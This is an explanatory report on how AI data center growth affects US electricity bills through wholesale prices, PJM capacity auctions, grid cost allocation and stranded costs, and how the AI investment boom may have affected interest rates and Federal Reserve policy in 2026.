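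The result covers only some counties, which may not be typical. E3 calls the average increase small and says estimating the effect of today's large clusters would take more research. Comparing counties can also understate the increase, because utilities usually charge the same rates across many counties. If a data center raises rates throughout a utility's territory, customers in neighboring counties pay more too, which shrinks the difference between those counties and the host county.

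*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also found higher electricity prices in counties with more exposure to data center growth. It used a shift-share design, which predicts local growth from a county's earlier characteristics and the industry's national growth. This keeps a local event, such as a sudden fall in power prices, from both prompting construction and distorting the estimated effect. The estimated price increase appears later than the effects on construction.

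That timing is hard to reconcile with Watten and colleagues' argument that data centers lower prices in the long run as the grid expands. One possible explanation is that a utility builds first and regulators add the cost to customers' bills afterward. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), a study of counties from 2010 to 2024, identifies a lag in grid construction three years after a county's first data center. Customers could then pay for scarce power in the early years and for new equipment in the later ones. But the two studies use different instruments, areas and periods, which could also explain the disagreement.

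Ryu and Hiatt matched data center capacity to each utility's household prices from 2015 to 2025. When capacity in a utility's territory doubled, prices were 0.62 percent higher, or about $1 per megawatt-hour, which is less than $1 a month for a typical household. The effect appeared mainly at electric cooperatives, which their customers own, and at city-owned utilities. They found no statistically significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68 percent of customers.

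As NCEA explains, smaller utilities are probably more exposed to wholesale prices because they have fewer customers and less ability to lock in prices. NCEA doesn't claim that this retail result proves that data centers raised prices. A fast-growing area may attract data centers and also need new power lines for its new residents, and the estimate would then be too high.

Cryptocurrency mining is an earlier case of buildings full of computers that run day and night. *When Technology Processors Come to Town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023), which Kay and colleagues cite, found that mining raised retail electricity prices and that the extra tax revenue made up for only part of the cost. This shows that computing can raise what other customers pay, but not how much AI data centers have raised it. Watten and colleagues left mining out of their data because its pattern of electricity use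 may be very different.

### How wholesale prices can rise while retail prices fall

Wholesale prices can rise by a few percent while average retail prices fall slightly, because new demand makes energy more expensive but spreads the fixed cost of the grid over more kilowatt-hours.

Kay and colleagues worked out when the saving on fixed costs is large enough. Let F be the fixed costs, D the electricity sold and V the cost of energy per kilowatt-hour. The retail price is

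F ÷ D + V

Now data centers increase sales by a fraction d, and energy costs rise by a fraction v. If fixed costs don't change at all, the new price is

F ÷ [D(1 + d)] + V(1 + v)

The new price is no higher than the old one if the saving on fixed costs is at least as large as the increase in energy costs:

(F ÷ D) × d ÷ (1 + d) ≥ V × v

Two more terms turn this into a condition about the household's bill. Let s be the share of the original price that pays for fixed costs, so that F ÷ D is s times the price and V is (1 - s) times the price. Let η (eta) be the elasticity of supply, d ÷ v, the percentage increase in output that comes with a 1 percent increase in energy costs. A high η means that plants can produce more without much increase in cost. Substituting and rearranging gives

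s ≥ (1 + d) ÷ (1 + d + η)

Suppose data centers add 5 percent to demand, so d = 0.05. If η is 0.8, energy costs rise by 6.25 percent, and fixed costs must make up at least 1.05 ÷ 1.85, or about 57 percent, of the price. If η is 0.25, energy costs rise by 20 percent, and the minimum share is 1.05 ÷ 1.30, or about 81 percent.

For a price of 16 cents, of which 10 cents (62.5 percent) pays for fixed costs, the results are as follows:

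| Cents per kilowatt-hour | Before | After, η = 0.8 | After, η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | 10.00 | 9.52 | 9.52 |
| Energy | 6.00 | 6.38 | 7.20 |
| Retail price | 16.00 | 15.90 | 16.72 |

With η at 0.8, energy costs rise by about 6 percent, near the top of the national estimate for wholesale prices, but the price households pay still falls slightly. When supply is tight, the same new demand raises that price by 4.5 percent.

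In the median market that Kay and colleagues modeled, fixed costs must make up at least 56 percent of the bill, and many markets need more than 80 percent. Actual bills may be close to the median threshold. Watten and colleagues cite figures for 2014 to 2016 that put the Northeast's average wholesale price at about 4 cents and its average retail price above 10 cents, which leaves roughly 60 percent of the retail price for costs other than wholesale power. Households usually pay more than other customers, so that percentage may be higher for them. If many places are this close to the threshold, it is not surprising that studies find small effects in both directions.

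The condition favors data centers because it assumes they require no new fixed spending. In the example with η at 0.8, an increase of just over 1 percent in total fixed costs would cancel the household's saving. The formula also assumes that data centers pay the same fixed costs per kilowatt-hour as everyone else, but whether they do depends on how regulators divide those costs.

The condition can also be too strict. It applies the higher cost of energy to every kilowatt-hour, which makes sense where utilities buy their power at auction. But a regulated utility with its own plants charges for what they cost to run. If it produces the first 100 units of power for 6 cents each and the next five for 7.2 cents each, its average energy cost rises only to about 6.06 cents. Even in the tight-supply example, its customers would pay about 15.6 cents in total, less than before. This may help explain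 why LBNL's researchers found PJM to be an exception, since many utilities there buy power in its market.

Watten and colleagues treat the cost of additional power similarly. In their theory, new demand lowers the average price whenever serving it costs less than that average, and they expect this to have been true nearly everywhere in the country. They acknowledge that a large increase in demand can also raise what existing customers pay in auction markets, and they warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could make new supply more expensive than existing supply. The capital cost of an efficient gas plant has already risen by about 60 percent.

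### Prices since 2024 and projections to 2028

The EPRI study ends in 2024, so it misses 2025, when retail electricity prices began to rise faster than inflation. The 2.6 percent real increase that year doesn't prove that data centers had started to raise bills. On an average price of about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, it amounts to a little over a third of a cent. Kay and colleagues estimate that all existing data centers together had added 0.05 to 0.2 cents to wholesale energy prices by late 2025, and much of that effect predated 2025. Data centers' effect on energy prices therefore can't explain much of the year's increase. In PJM, capacity prices are a more likely explanation, because a large increase in them took effect in June 2025.

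LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) covers prices only through 2025, even in its July update. For 2026, the online newsletter computeheatrate reports in *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?* that wholesale power costs in PJM rose 76 percent early in the year. Like the 267 percent figure, this is a change over time with no comparison group, so it includes the effects of fuel, weather and other factors as well as data centers. The increase is also many times larger than any estimate of data centers' effect on wholesale prices by 2025, so data centers are unlikely to explain all of it.

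Data centers may be having a larger effect on electricity prices this year through the price of natural gas. Watten and colleagues roughly calculated that generating power for data centers used only about 2 percent of the country's natural gas in 2024. They expected little effect on the gas price because exports connect the American market to a much larger world market. But the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has pushed American export terminals to capacity. When the terminals are full, extra gas can't leave the country, so domestic demand has more influence on the domestic price. None of the retail or wholesale estimates includes this effect.

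Kay and colleagues also used their model to project prices for 2028. They took demand without data centers from a 2021 government forecast, made before the AI boom, and then added the power plants and data centers that companies plan to build. If every announced data center opens on time and runs at full power, wholesale prices could be about 50 percent higher than without data centers. In some months the difference would be more than $40 per megawatt-hour, and in many hours power plants could not meet demand. The researchers consider this case highly improbable. In a more moderate case, with 40 percent less new capacity than companies have announced, prices rise by about 20 percent.

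Kay and colleagues don't attach probabilities to these scenarios. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, describes forecasts of data center demand as "highly divergent and uncertain". Supply is uncertain too. If a quarter of new power plants exist only because of data centers, the model overstates the price effect by about 10 percent in late 2028. Keeping coal plants open would lower prices considerably in a few regions, while canceling planned wind and solar farms would increase the costs that data centers impose on everyone else.

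In the moderate and low scenarios, data centers add between $5 and $20 per megawatt-hour. For a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month, that is $4.50 to $18 a month if the utility passes on the full amount, not counting any savings on fixed costs or any charges for new power lines.

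## Who pays for the power plants and grid that data centers need

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills by adding to the cost of energy, capacity and wires. Some regions buy capacity at auction, and regulators divide the cost of wires among customers.

### How an auction turns a small shortage into a large price

PJM runs the country's best-known capacity auction, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi et al., 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, describes how the auction works.

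PJM starts by forecasting the highest demand in a delivery year, which runs from June to May. The forecast includes data centers that utilities expect to connect by then. PJM then adds a reserve large enough that the region should run short of power on only one day in ten years. The total is the amount of capacity it tries to buy.

Plant owners then offer capacity at a price. PJM counts only the output it can rely on in the worst hours, so 100 megawatts of eight-hour batteries counted as 70 in the auction for 2027/28.

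Households don't bid in the auction, so PJM draws a demand curve on their behalf. If supply is 99 percent of the target or less, the price is at its maximum. It falls to half the maximum at 101.5 percent and to zero at 106 percent. As in an energy auction, PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price. In this auction, that is the price at which the offers meet the curve.

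The price therefore falls from its maximum to zero as supply rises by seven percentage points. Suppose the target is 150,000 megawatts, existing plants can supply 151,500, and the maximum price is $300 per megawatt per day. Supply is 101 percent of the target, so the price is $180. New data centers then raise the target by 1,500 megawatts, and nobody can build a plant in time. Supply is now 100 percent of the target, and the price rises to $240.

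The plants collect an extra $3.3 billion a year. The data centers pay about $130 million for their own capacity, and everyone else pays about $3.2 billion more than before for the same plants.

### PJM's prices since 2024

PJM's capacity price rose ninefold in a single auction and has stayed high. The prices and total charges below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column gives the amounts that PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes to data centers.

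| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Estimated price without the cap | Total charges | Due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no cap | $2.2bn | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | no cap | $14.7bn | $9.3bn (64%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1bn | $7.3bn (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4bn | $6.5bn (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4bn | $6.3bn (38%) |

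Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to federal regulators after the first price jump, and they accepted a settlement that temporarily caps the price at roughly $325. The cap now runs through the auction for 2029/30.

At the auction price, a household responsible for 3 kilowatts of peak demand would pay less than $3 a month in 2024/25 and about $30 in 2028/29. Some households pay less, because utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts are partly or wholly shielded from the auction (PJM, 2026).

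High prices are supposed to attract new plants but have so far attracted very few. The latest auction secured 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, less than half a percent of the total, and PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its target. Lahvis and colleagues cite estimates that a new gas plant costs around $3,000 per kilowatt, compared with $1,100 in a 2022 estimate for PJM. Gas turbine makers have long order backlogs, and gas projects in PJM took an average of 7.4 years to get from application to connection agreement.

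At a price near $325 per megawatt per day, customers pay many old plants over twice what would keep them open, while a developer may still lose money on a new one. The market monitor calculated that typical gas, diesel, solar and wind plants needed between $79 and $149 in 2025 to cover the costs they could avoid by closing. Estimates by the Brattle Group, PJM's consultant, of what a new gas plant needs from the capacity market range from under $200 to more than $500. The auction guarantees the price for only one year, and a gas plant takes decades to pay off.

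### How much of the increase comes from data centers

The monitor estimates data centers' effect by comparing each auction's result with what it would have been without them. For 2025/26, data centers raised total charges by 174.3 percent, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2025). That increase made up about 64 percent of the final total. Over all four auctions, data centers accounted for 46.2 percent of the total, or $29.4 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

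Very little of this money bought extra capacity. Lahvis and colleagues report that data centers raised charges in the 2026/27 auction by 82.1 percent but the amount of capacity by only 0.7 percent. The increase was $7.3 billion for a little over 900 megawatts, or nearly $8 million per megawatt for one year. Building a new gas plant costs about $3 million per megawatt. Nearly all of the $7.3 billion went toward higher prices for existing plants.

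Data centers' share of charges has fallen since 2025/26, mainly because the cap limits how much they can add. Without the cap, they would have raised charges for 2027/28 by 283 percent and accounted for about 74 percent of the total.

Much of the cost also comes from forecasts of demand. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the 2027/28 auction, $6.2 billion was for data centers not yet built, according to Utility Dive. These forecasts can be far off. In summer 2025, the large new loads that utilities had predicted in three areas of PJM did not appear at all, while those in the Chicago area and Dominion's territory in Virginia were 14 and 12 percent higher than predicted. PJM has since tightened its rules, and a project generally must make a financial commitment before it is included in the forecast. In November the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM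 to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*).

E3 estimates a smaller share for data centers. It attributes about half of the price increase between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions to growth in demand, mostly from data centers, and the other half to power plant retirements and changes to the auction rules. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the analysis and reviewed it before publication, though E3 says the conclusions are its own.

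On the same basis, the monitor's estimate is about three-quarters, or $9.3 billion of a $12.5 billion increase in charges. The comparison is rough because that year's auction also included Dominion's territory. But both estimates could be reasonable, since the causes reinforce each other. Suppose supply starts at 106 percent of the target, and growing demand and plant retirements each reduce it by 3.5 points. Together they move the price from zero to the maximum. With only one of them, supply would be 102.5 percent of the target and the price would be 39 percent of the maximum. Each cause can therefore be said to account for 61 percent of the price, so the two shares add up to more than 100 percent. The monitor compares the actual price with what it would have been without data centers, which gives a larger number than dividing the increase among several causes.

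One of the rule changes followed a storm in December 2022, when many gas plants failed in the cold. PJM began to count less of their output, which reduced supply on paper without any plant closing. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) mainly blame PJM's modeling and auction design. They estimate that errors in its model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own model of the grid. PJM attributes the shortage for 2027/28 to a surge in data center demand and "global supply chain friction" (*2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*).

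Data centers now raise bills in PJM mainly through capacity charges. PJM's market monitor estimates that in the first half of 2026, data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to the cost of wholesale power through these charges, about 10 percent of the total. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more if its supplier passed on the whole amount. The Dallas Fed used a model to estimate data centers' effect on energy prices in Virginia and the Carolinas, which it put at about $5 per megawatt-hour. But wholesale power in PJM cost $38 more per megawatt-hour than a year earlier, and most of that increase came from energy rather than capacity.

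### How regulators divide the cost of the grid

Once a state commission has decided how much a utility may collect, it divides the total among classes of customers, such as homes, shops and factories. According to E3, the commission usually starts by sorting costs into generation, transmission, local distribution and customer service. It then identifies what drives each cost, which may be the kilowatt-hours people use, their demand at peak times or the number of customers. Finally, it charges each class according to its share of that driver. For example, if homes use 40 percent of the kilowatt-hours, they pay 40 percent of the fuel costs.

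The commission usually divides the cost of a high-voltage line among customers by their share of demand in the peak hour. It does not have to consider who made the line necessary. If a utility builds a line for a single data center that accounts for 20 percent of peak demand, the data center pays 20 percent of the cost and everyone else pays 80 percent.

The data center also takes on 20 percent of the cost of the old grid, which may be worth more to other customers than the new line costs them. Let O be the yearly cost of the existing grid, N the yearly cost of what the utility builds for the data center, and s the data center's share of the peak. Other customers used to pay O and now pay (1 - s) × (O + N). They are worse off if

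N > O × s ÷ (1 - s)

Suppose the old grid costs $300 million a year and new data centers pay 20 percent of the combined cost of the old grid and the new equipment. Other customers' total bill rises only if the new equipment costs more than $75 million a year. If it costs $40 million, their total falls from $300 million to $272 million. If it costs $100 million, their total rises to $320 million.

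Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Harvard ELI, 2025) that this way of sharing costs no longer makes sense, because utilities used to expand for the benefit of nearly everyone and now expand for a few very large companies.

Martin and Peskoe also describe ways a data center can avoid paying even its ordinary share, such as a special contract with a utility. Few outsiders take part in the proceedings to approve these contracts, and the companies often keep the terms secret, so nobody can check whether the price covers the cost (Salata Institute's *How you subsidize big tech with your electricity bill*). Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at 'staggering' cost to consumers* reports that Martin and Peskoe cite a lawsuit alleging that Duke Energy hid a $325 million discount for one large customer and planned to "shift the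 cost" to others.

The split between federal and state regulation can also shift costs to households. Federal regulators approve how a region's utilities share the cost of interstate lines, and each state then decides how its own utility's customers split the bill. A data center can increase the utility's share while the state still uses a formula based on older patterns of demand. Households then pay most of the increase.

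E3 reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. One was its own study for a legislative commission in Virginia, the world's largest data center market. Another, of Amazon's data centers in four utility territories, found that each site paid an average of $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. E3 acknowledges that there are few such studies and that a real risk remains. The findings also describe a period when the grid had more room, which means N in the formula was small, and it may grow. Studies of whether a customer covers its own costs leave out its effect on the auction price that others pay.

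The Cornell estimate that operators pay only about 38 percent of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth would contradict E3's finding if it counts everything they will pay over the life of the equipment, because other customers would then carry most of the cost. If it counts only what operators pay up front, they may cover much of the other 62 percent later through their monthly bills, and the two findings are compatible. Gioino gives only the result, without saying which payments it counts, whether "infrastructure" includes power plants, or how many of the upgrades utilities would have made anyway. Without those details, the estimate is weak support for the claim that households pay 62 percent.

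### When the data center never arrives

Households face the most risk when a utility builds for a customer that doesn't come. This creates a stranded cost, which is money the utility has spent on equipment that earns less than expected.

Suppose a developer cancels a data center after a utility has spent $500 million on a line and substations for it. Recovering the money over 40 years takes $12.5 million a year. In the first year, the utility's 8 percent return on the $500 million adds $40 million, and taxes and upkeep add $7.5 million, for a total of $60 million.

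If regulators decide that the spending was reasonable when the utility made it, the other customers pay. If the utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, $60 million adds 0.6 cents to the price of each. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays $5.40 more, and the charge shrinks only slowly as the utility pays off the investment. Regulators can instead refuse to let the utility collect the money, and then its shareholders lose. A new factory might also use the line.

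A canceled project can cost households money through the capacity auction too. If PJM raises its target for a data center that never opens, customers pay the higher price for that year and get no refund.

### Making data centers pay

Utilities' main defense against stranded costs is the large-load tariff, a set of special terms for very big customers. E3 counts at least 38 new ones since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. AEP Ohio's tariff, which regulators approved in July 2025, requires new data centers larger than 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they signed up for, even if they use less. This requirement lasts up to 12 years, including four years in which they build up to full use. Data centers must also show that they are financially sound and pay an exit fee if they cancel.

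In the example above, a minimum payment of 85 percent would bring in $51 million of the first year's $60 million. The household's extra cost would fall from $5.40 a month to about 80 cents. But if the data center left after 12 years, the utility would still have $350 million of its investment to recover, and other customers could end up paying it.

The protection also depends on the company's ability to pay. If a developer that posted $100 million in collateral goes bankrupt just as the line is finished, $400 million of the cost is left uncovered. E3's *Large loads and data centers* reports that, in its modeling, collateral and exit fees can greatly reduce the risk. But most of these tariffs are too new to have been tested by a wave of cancellations.

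A tariff does not address the price of capacity in PJM's auction, so the market monitor wants PJM to buy data centers' capacity in a separate auction, where they would pay for the effect of their own demand on the price. It has also recommended that new data centers bring their own power plants. The monitor says this would limit or end the effect of uncertain demand forecasts on other customers, but the effect of data centers already on the grid would remain (American Public Power Association).

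Data centers' deals with power plants protect other customers from higher prices only if the plants are new. If a 500-megawatt data center buys all the output of an existing 500-megawatt nuclear plant, everyone else has 500 megawatts less, and the auction price rises just as it would have without the deal. PJM's board proposed in January that new large customers either bring new capacity or accept that PJM will cut their power first in a shortage. New capacity is hard to get quickly because data center companies must wait for the same scarce turbines as everyone else, and their orders can make plants for other customers more expensive. Accepting interruptions is faster and directly reduces peak demand, provided the data center does switch off.

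PJM also wants to buy the missing 6.8 gigawatts outside the normal auction, by offering new plants a fixed price for 15 years. The board's July proposal divides the cost among areas according to how much their peak demand is forecast to grow between 2026 and 2028. Within each area, the state has to arrange for data centers to pay. Lahvis and colleagues warn that PJM's default rules could otherwise spread the cost over all customers. If the data centers did not arrive, a 15-year commitment would be much more expensive than a one-year capacity payment.

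Voluntary promises such as the Ratepayer Protection Pledge are weaker than any of these measures, because the government has no formal way to enforce them. Amazon says it already pays all of its own electricity costs and cites E3's study as evidence. Even if every company did so, households would not be protected from higher auction prices. In the 1,500-megawatt example, the data centers paid their full $130 million, and everyone else still paid $3.2 billion more. The new power supply that companies promised in the pledge would help if the plants opened before the data centers did.

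Congress has also considered a bill on who should pay for grid upgrades, but it stalled in the Senate. A federal law could make data centers pay for high-voltage lines before the cost enters the regional pool, which would close the gap that Martin and Peskoe describe. It would have less influence over local wires and special contracts, because states control retail rates. Lawmakers would also have to define which upgrades a data center is responsible for. Neuman (2026) notes in *AI data centers* that it is hard to work out how much households benefit from new infrastructure and how much they pay for it. For example, a line built for a data center may also relieve an overloaded line that serves a nearby town, and someone has to decide how much that is worth to the town.

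## Whether AI investment has raised interest rates

Interest rates affect almost everyone who borrows, including families hundreds of miles from the nearest data center, while a capacity auction in PJM raises bills only for people who buy power there. In 2026, yields on US government bonds rose over the summer, and the Fed raised its policy rate in September. AI companies were borrowing and building at record speed, but there was also an oil shock, a large federal deficit and the aftermath of higher tariffs.

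### Three ways AI could raise rates

Every dollar of investment has to come from somebody's saving, at home or abroad. If AI builders want to invest more and savers don't save more, the interest rate rises until other borrowers cut their investment by the same amount. Suppose saving stays the same whatever the rate, AI builders want to invest another $200 billion a year, and each percentage-point rise in the rate leads other borrowers to invest $400 billion less. The rate then has to rise by half a point, or by a quarter of a point if foreigners send an extra $100 billion. Foreign money has been coming in, particularly to buy American shares, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026).

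Faster growth could also raise rates, and it could do so before AI has made anybody richer. Economists often write the link as

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is expected yearly growth in consumption per person. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the return people would want for postponing spending even if they expected to be no richer later, and θ (theta) measures how much they dislike swings in their standard of living. People who expect to be richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and the higher θ is, the more interest it takes to persuade them to save. With ρ at 1 percent, θ at 1.5 and expected growth at 1 percent, r is 2.5 percent. If expected growth rises to 1.5 percent, r rises to 3.25 percent.

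The g in this equation is growth in consumption, and much of AI's growth so far is in investment. Cristina Arellano, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, points out that technology makes up about 15 percent of what the country produces but only 7 percent of what it consumes, so a technology boom may raise the neutral rate less than its size suggests. It also matters whether AI will raise productive capacity once or make it grow faster for good, a question raised by economists at the New York Fed (2026). If AI makes the economy 5 percent larger over ten years and then stops adding to growth, g is half a percentage point higher for a decade and then returns to its earlier level.

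The evidence for this second mechanism is thin. American productivity began growing faster soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but Barlevy, Fisher and colleagues (2026), writing for the Chicago Fed, acknowledge that this may be a coincidence. PIMCO, a large bond investor, accepts the logic but finds little support for it in past data. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that some economists think the neutral rate has risen in recent years because of expected deficits and AI-driven productivity. This is hard to test because the usual methods need long runs of data, and only a few years have passed since 2020.

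The third mechanism is the Fed's response to any inflation that AI spending causes. The first two change the neutral rate and could last for decades, but the Fed's response can end when the inflation does.

### A model of the boom

Melina and Villa (2025), in *From Servers to Rates*, tried to put numbers on these effects in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They took a standard model of the American economy, with households, companies and a central bank, and split its capital in two. One part is information and communication technology (ICT), meaning computers, communications equipment and software. The other part is everything else. In simplified notation, output is

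Y = A × K^α × E^(1 − α)

where A is general productivity, K is the non-ICT capital and α is that capital's share of income. E combines ICT capital (C) with labor (L):

E = [a × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + b × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weights a and b reflect how much each contributes. The important number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computers can replace workers. If σ is below 1, companies need more workers to make good use of more computers, but if it is above 1, they can use computers instead.

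Melina and Villa estimated the model on quarterly data from 1980 to mid-2024. Their estimate of σ is 1.51, with a 95 percent range of 0.94 to 2.07, so computers have mildly substituted for labor. For the years since 2000, the estimate is 1.12, with a range of 0.48 to 1.77.

In the model, a technology boom is a shock that makes it easier to turn ICT spending into working equipment. After a shock of typical size, ICT investment rises by almost 10 percent at its peak, output is about 0.6 percent higher over five years, and annual inflation rises by about 0.1 percentage point. The central bank gradually raises its policy rate. But the neutral rate falls at first, because households save more to take advantage of higher expected returns, and only later rises above its starting point. An investment boom in this model therefore generates some of the saving needed to fund it, which weakens the first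 mechanism. Over the whole period, these shocks explain only 1 to 3 percent of the movement in the neutral rate, while changes in demand for safe assets explain more than half.

Melina and Villa then used the model to simulate two possible booms. In the conservative one, ICT investment rises from about 4 percent of GDP to 4.3 percent by 2029. In the ambitious one, it reaches 5 percent. The table shows the average effect over five years, in percentage points a year for growth and inflation and percentage points for the neutral rate.

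| Boom | Computers and workers | GDP growth | Inflation | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Estimated relation (σ = 1.51) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Conservative | Need each other (σ = 0.5) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Conservative | Replace each other (σ = 3) | 0.11 | 0.09 | -0.02 |
| Ambitious | Estimated relation (σ = 1.51) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Ambitious | Need each other (σ = 0.5) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
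| Ambitious | Replace each other (σ = 3) | 0.22 | 0.17 | -0.03 |

With σ at its estimated value, the boom barely moves the neutral rate, and the central bank's response to inflation raises interest rates considerably more. In the model's estimated policy rule, the bank eventually raises its rate by 1.92 percentage points for each extra point of inflation, so 0.23 points of extra inflation would add roughly 0.4 points to the policy rate.

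The effect is far larger if companies need workers to use the computers they buy, because they then hire more people, wages and consumption rise, and households save less. Part of the difference arises because the researchers required investment to follow the same path in every case. Companies are less eager to buy computers when they also have to hire people to use them, so the same investment requires a bigger technological improvement, which has bigger effects on the rest of the economy.

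Investment has already grown faster than in either scenario. The five largest builders are on course to spend about $800 billion in 2026, roughly $550 billion to $600 billion more than in 2024. Even if only half of that increase counts as American ICT investment, that half equals nearly 1 percent of GDP, an increase that the ambitious scenario spreads over five years. The model is linear, so doubling the boom doubles its effects. The neutral rate would then still be only 0.04 percentage points higher with σ at 1.51, but almost 1.5 points higher with σ at 0.5.

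Wages give some idea of which case is closer to the truth. If AI equipment strongly raised the demand for labor, pay should be growing quickly. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.1 percent in the year to August 2026, which was slower than prices and slower than earnings had grown a year earlier. Electricians and machinists who work on data centers have had notable raises, but workers in general have not. This is only weak evidence against the large effects, because an oil shock also cuts real wages.

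The model has no foreign trade or foreign lenders. It also leaves out any direct effect of AI on general productivity, which is a large part of the second mechanism, and does not let higher bond sales raise yields.

### What the Fed did in 2026

In July the Fed kept its policy rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent, though three of the 12 voting members wanted an increase. On September 16 it raised the rate by a quarter point, to 3.75 to 4 percent. The vote was unanimous, according to Barrett's *Fed minutes show most officials expected another rate hike before year's end* (2026). Fed officials' median forecast for the policy rate at the end of 2026 rose from 3.8 to 4.1 percent, and 16 of 18 expected at least one more increase this year, according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026).

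In October the Fed held the rate by a vote of 10 to 2 (EconoTimes, *Fed Minutes Leave December Rate Decision Open as Officials Weigh Data*, 2026). The decision was "a close call", according to the minutes quoted in Rogers' *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (2026). Almost all officials thought further increases would likely be appropriate, Lichtenberg reports. For the next meeting, on December 8 and 9, traders in mid-November put the odds of a quarter-point increase at about 96 percent and saw a small chance of a half-point increase. Fed governor Christopher Waller had said a half-point increase should be considered if inflation was high.

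It is hard to say how much of the September increase was due to AI. The Fed's staff put inflation at 3.6 percent in the year to August under a new measurement method, and attributed the rise mostly to past tariffs, energy and input costs, and AI's effect on technology prices. The Fed did not publish how much each contributed, but Melina and Villa's estimates allow a rough check. At their estimated σ, a boom twice the size of their ambitious one adds about half a point to inflation. Without that half point, inflation would still have been above 3 percent, well over the Fed's 2 percent goal. At a σ of 0.5, the same boom adds 1.7 points, enough to account for the entire overshoot. The wage figures fit the first case better, so the Fed would probably have had a reason to tighten even without AI, though perhaps a less urgent one.

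The Fed's policy rate is also still low after inflation. The midpoint of its range is 3.9 percent, only about 0.3 points above inflation. If the real neutral rate is 1 percent, the Fed is still stimulating the economy. It cut its rate by 0.75 points in 2025, while AI spending was already growing fast, and EY expects it to reverse some or all of those cuts.

### Bond yields and AI debt

Between the Federal Reserve's July and September meetings, yields on two- to ten-year government bonds rose by about 0.35 percentage points, according to the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026). Part of the increase reflected expectations of a higher policy rate and strong economic data. Traders and analysts also cited geopolitics, uncertainty about the Treasury's program for buying back its own bonds, and competition for capital from companies borrowing to build AI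 infrastructure. The minutes don't estimate how much any of these factors contributed.

If mortgage rates followed the full 35-basis-point rise, a family taking out a $400,000 mortgage for 30 years at 6.35 percent instead of 6 percent would pay about $91 more a month. If AI debt caused a quarter of the rise, it would account for about $23 of that, though the true share could be smaller or larger. AI may also have contributed indirectly, since expectations of a higher policy rate depend partly on AI's effect on inflation.

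After the September meeting, Warsh similarly attributed higher yields to stronger growth expectations, demand for capital from the AI boom, and geopolitics. EY noticed that he left out the widening federal deficit, a large omission given that it is running at about $2 trillion a year, according to Fortune (2026). The five largest AI builders are spending about $800 billion in 2026, so even if they borrowed half of that, they would borrow only a fifth as much as the government. They also compete with other corporate borrowers, since estimates of all the investment-grade bonds due this year ran as high as $2.25 trillion. The comparison with the deficit somewhat understates the pressure from AI, because smaller data center developers also borrow and the largest builders sell unusually long bonds, which leave investors more exposed to changes in rates. But the government still borrows much more.

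Mike Dolan, a columnist for Reuters, argues that bond markets may finally be adjusting to the latest AI spending plans. He points to AI-led share indexes and long-term yields rising together. Both tend to rise when investors expect more growth and investment, whereas yields that rise from fear of inflation or of the Fed usually hurt shares. This pattern fits some months better than others. From July to September, shares edged up and AI infrastructure companies did best. From June to July, yields also rose by 25 to 30 basis points, but shares slipped, and the Fed's market staff attributed the higher yields largely to expectations about its own policy.

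Spreads, the extra yield companies pay over government bonds of similar length, are more informative. Hyperscalers' spreads widened during the summer relative to those of other sound companies and stayed wide in September. The Fed's market staff linked this to the number and length of the bonds hyperscalers were selling. Spreads for companies in general hardly changed in June and July and remained very low by historical standards. Investors have therefore been charging AI builders more to borrow, with little sign that they were charging other companies more as a result. Other companies could still pay more if AI debt raised government yields, on which all these rates are based.

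### Other central banks

Central bankers at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok described a worldwide competition for capital, Reuters reported on October 16. Martins Kazaks, who helps set rates at the European Central Bank, called AI investment one of the key factors raising the cost of capital, according to a Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网's *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026). Lesetja Kganyago, governor of South Africa's central bank, said the neutral rate was higher but he could not tell by how much. Huw Pill of the Bank of England expected rates to be a little higher on average.

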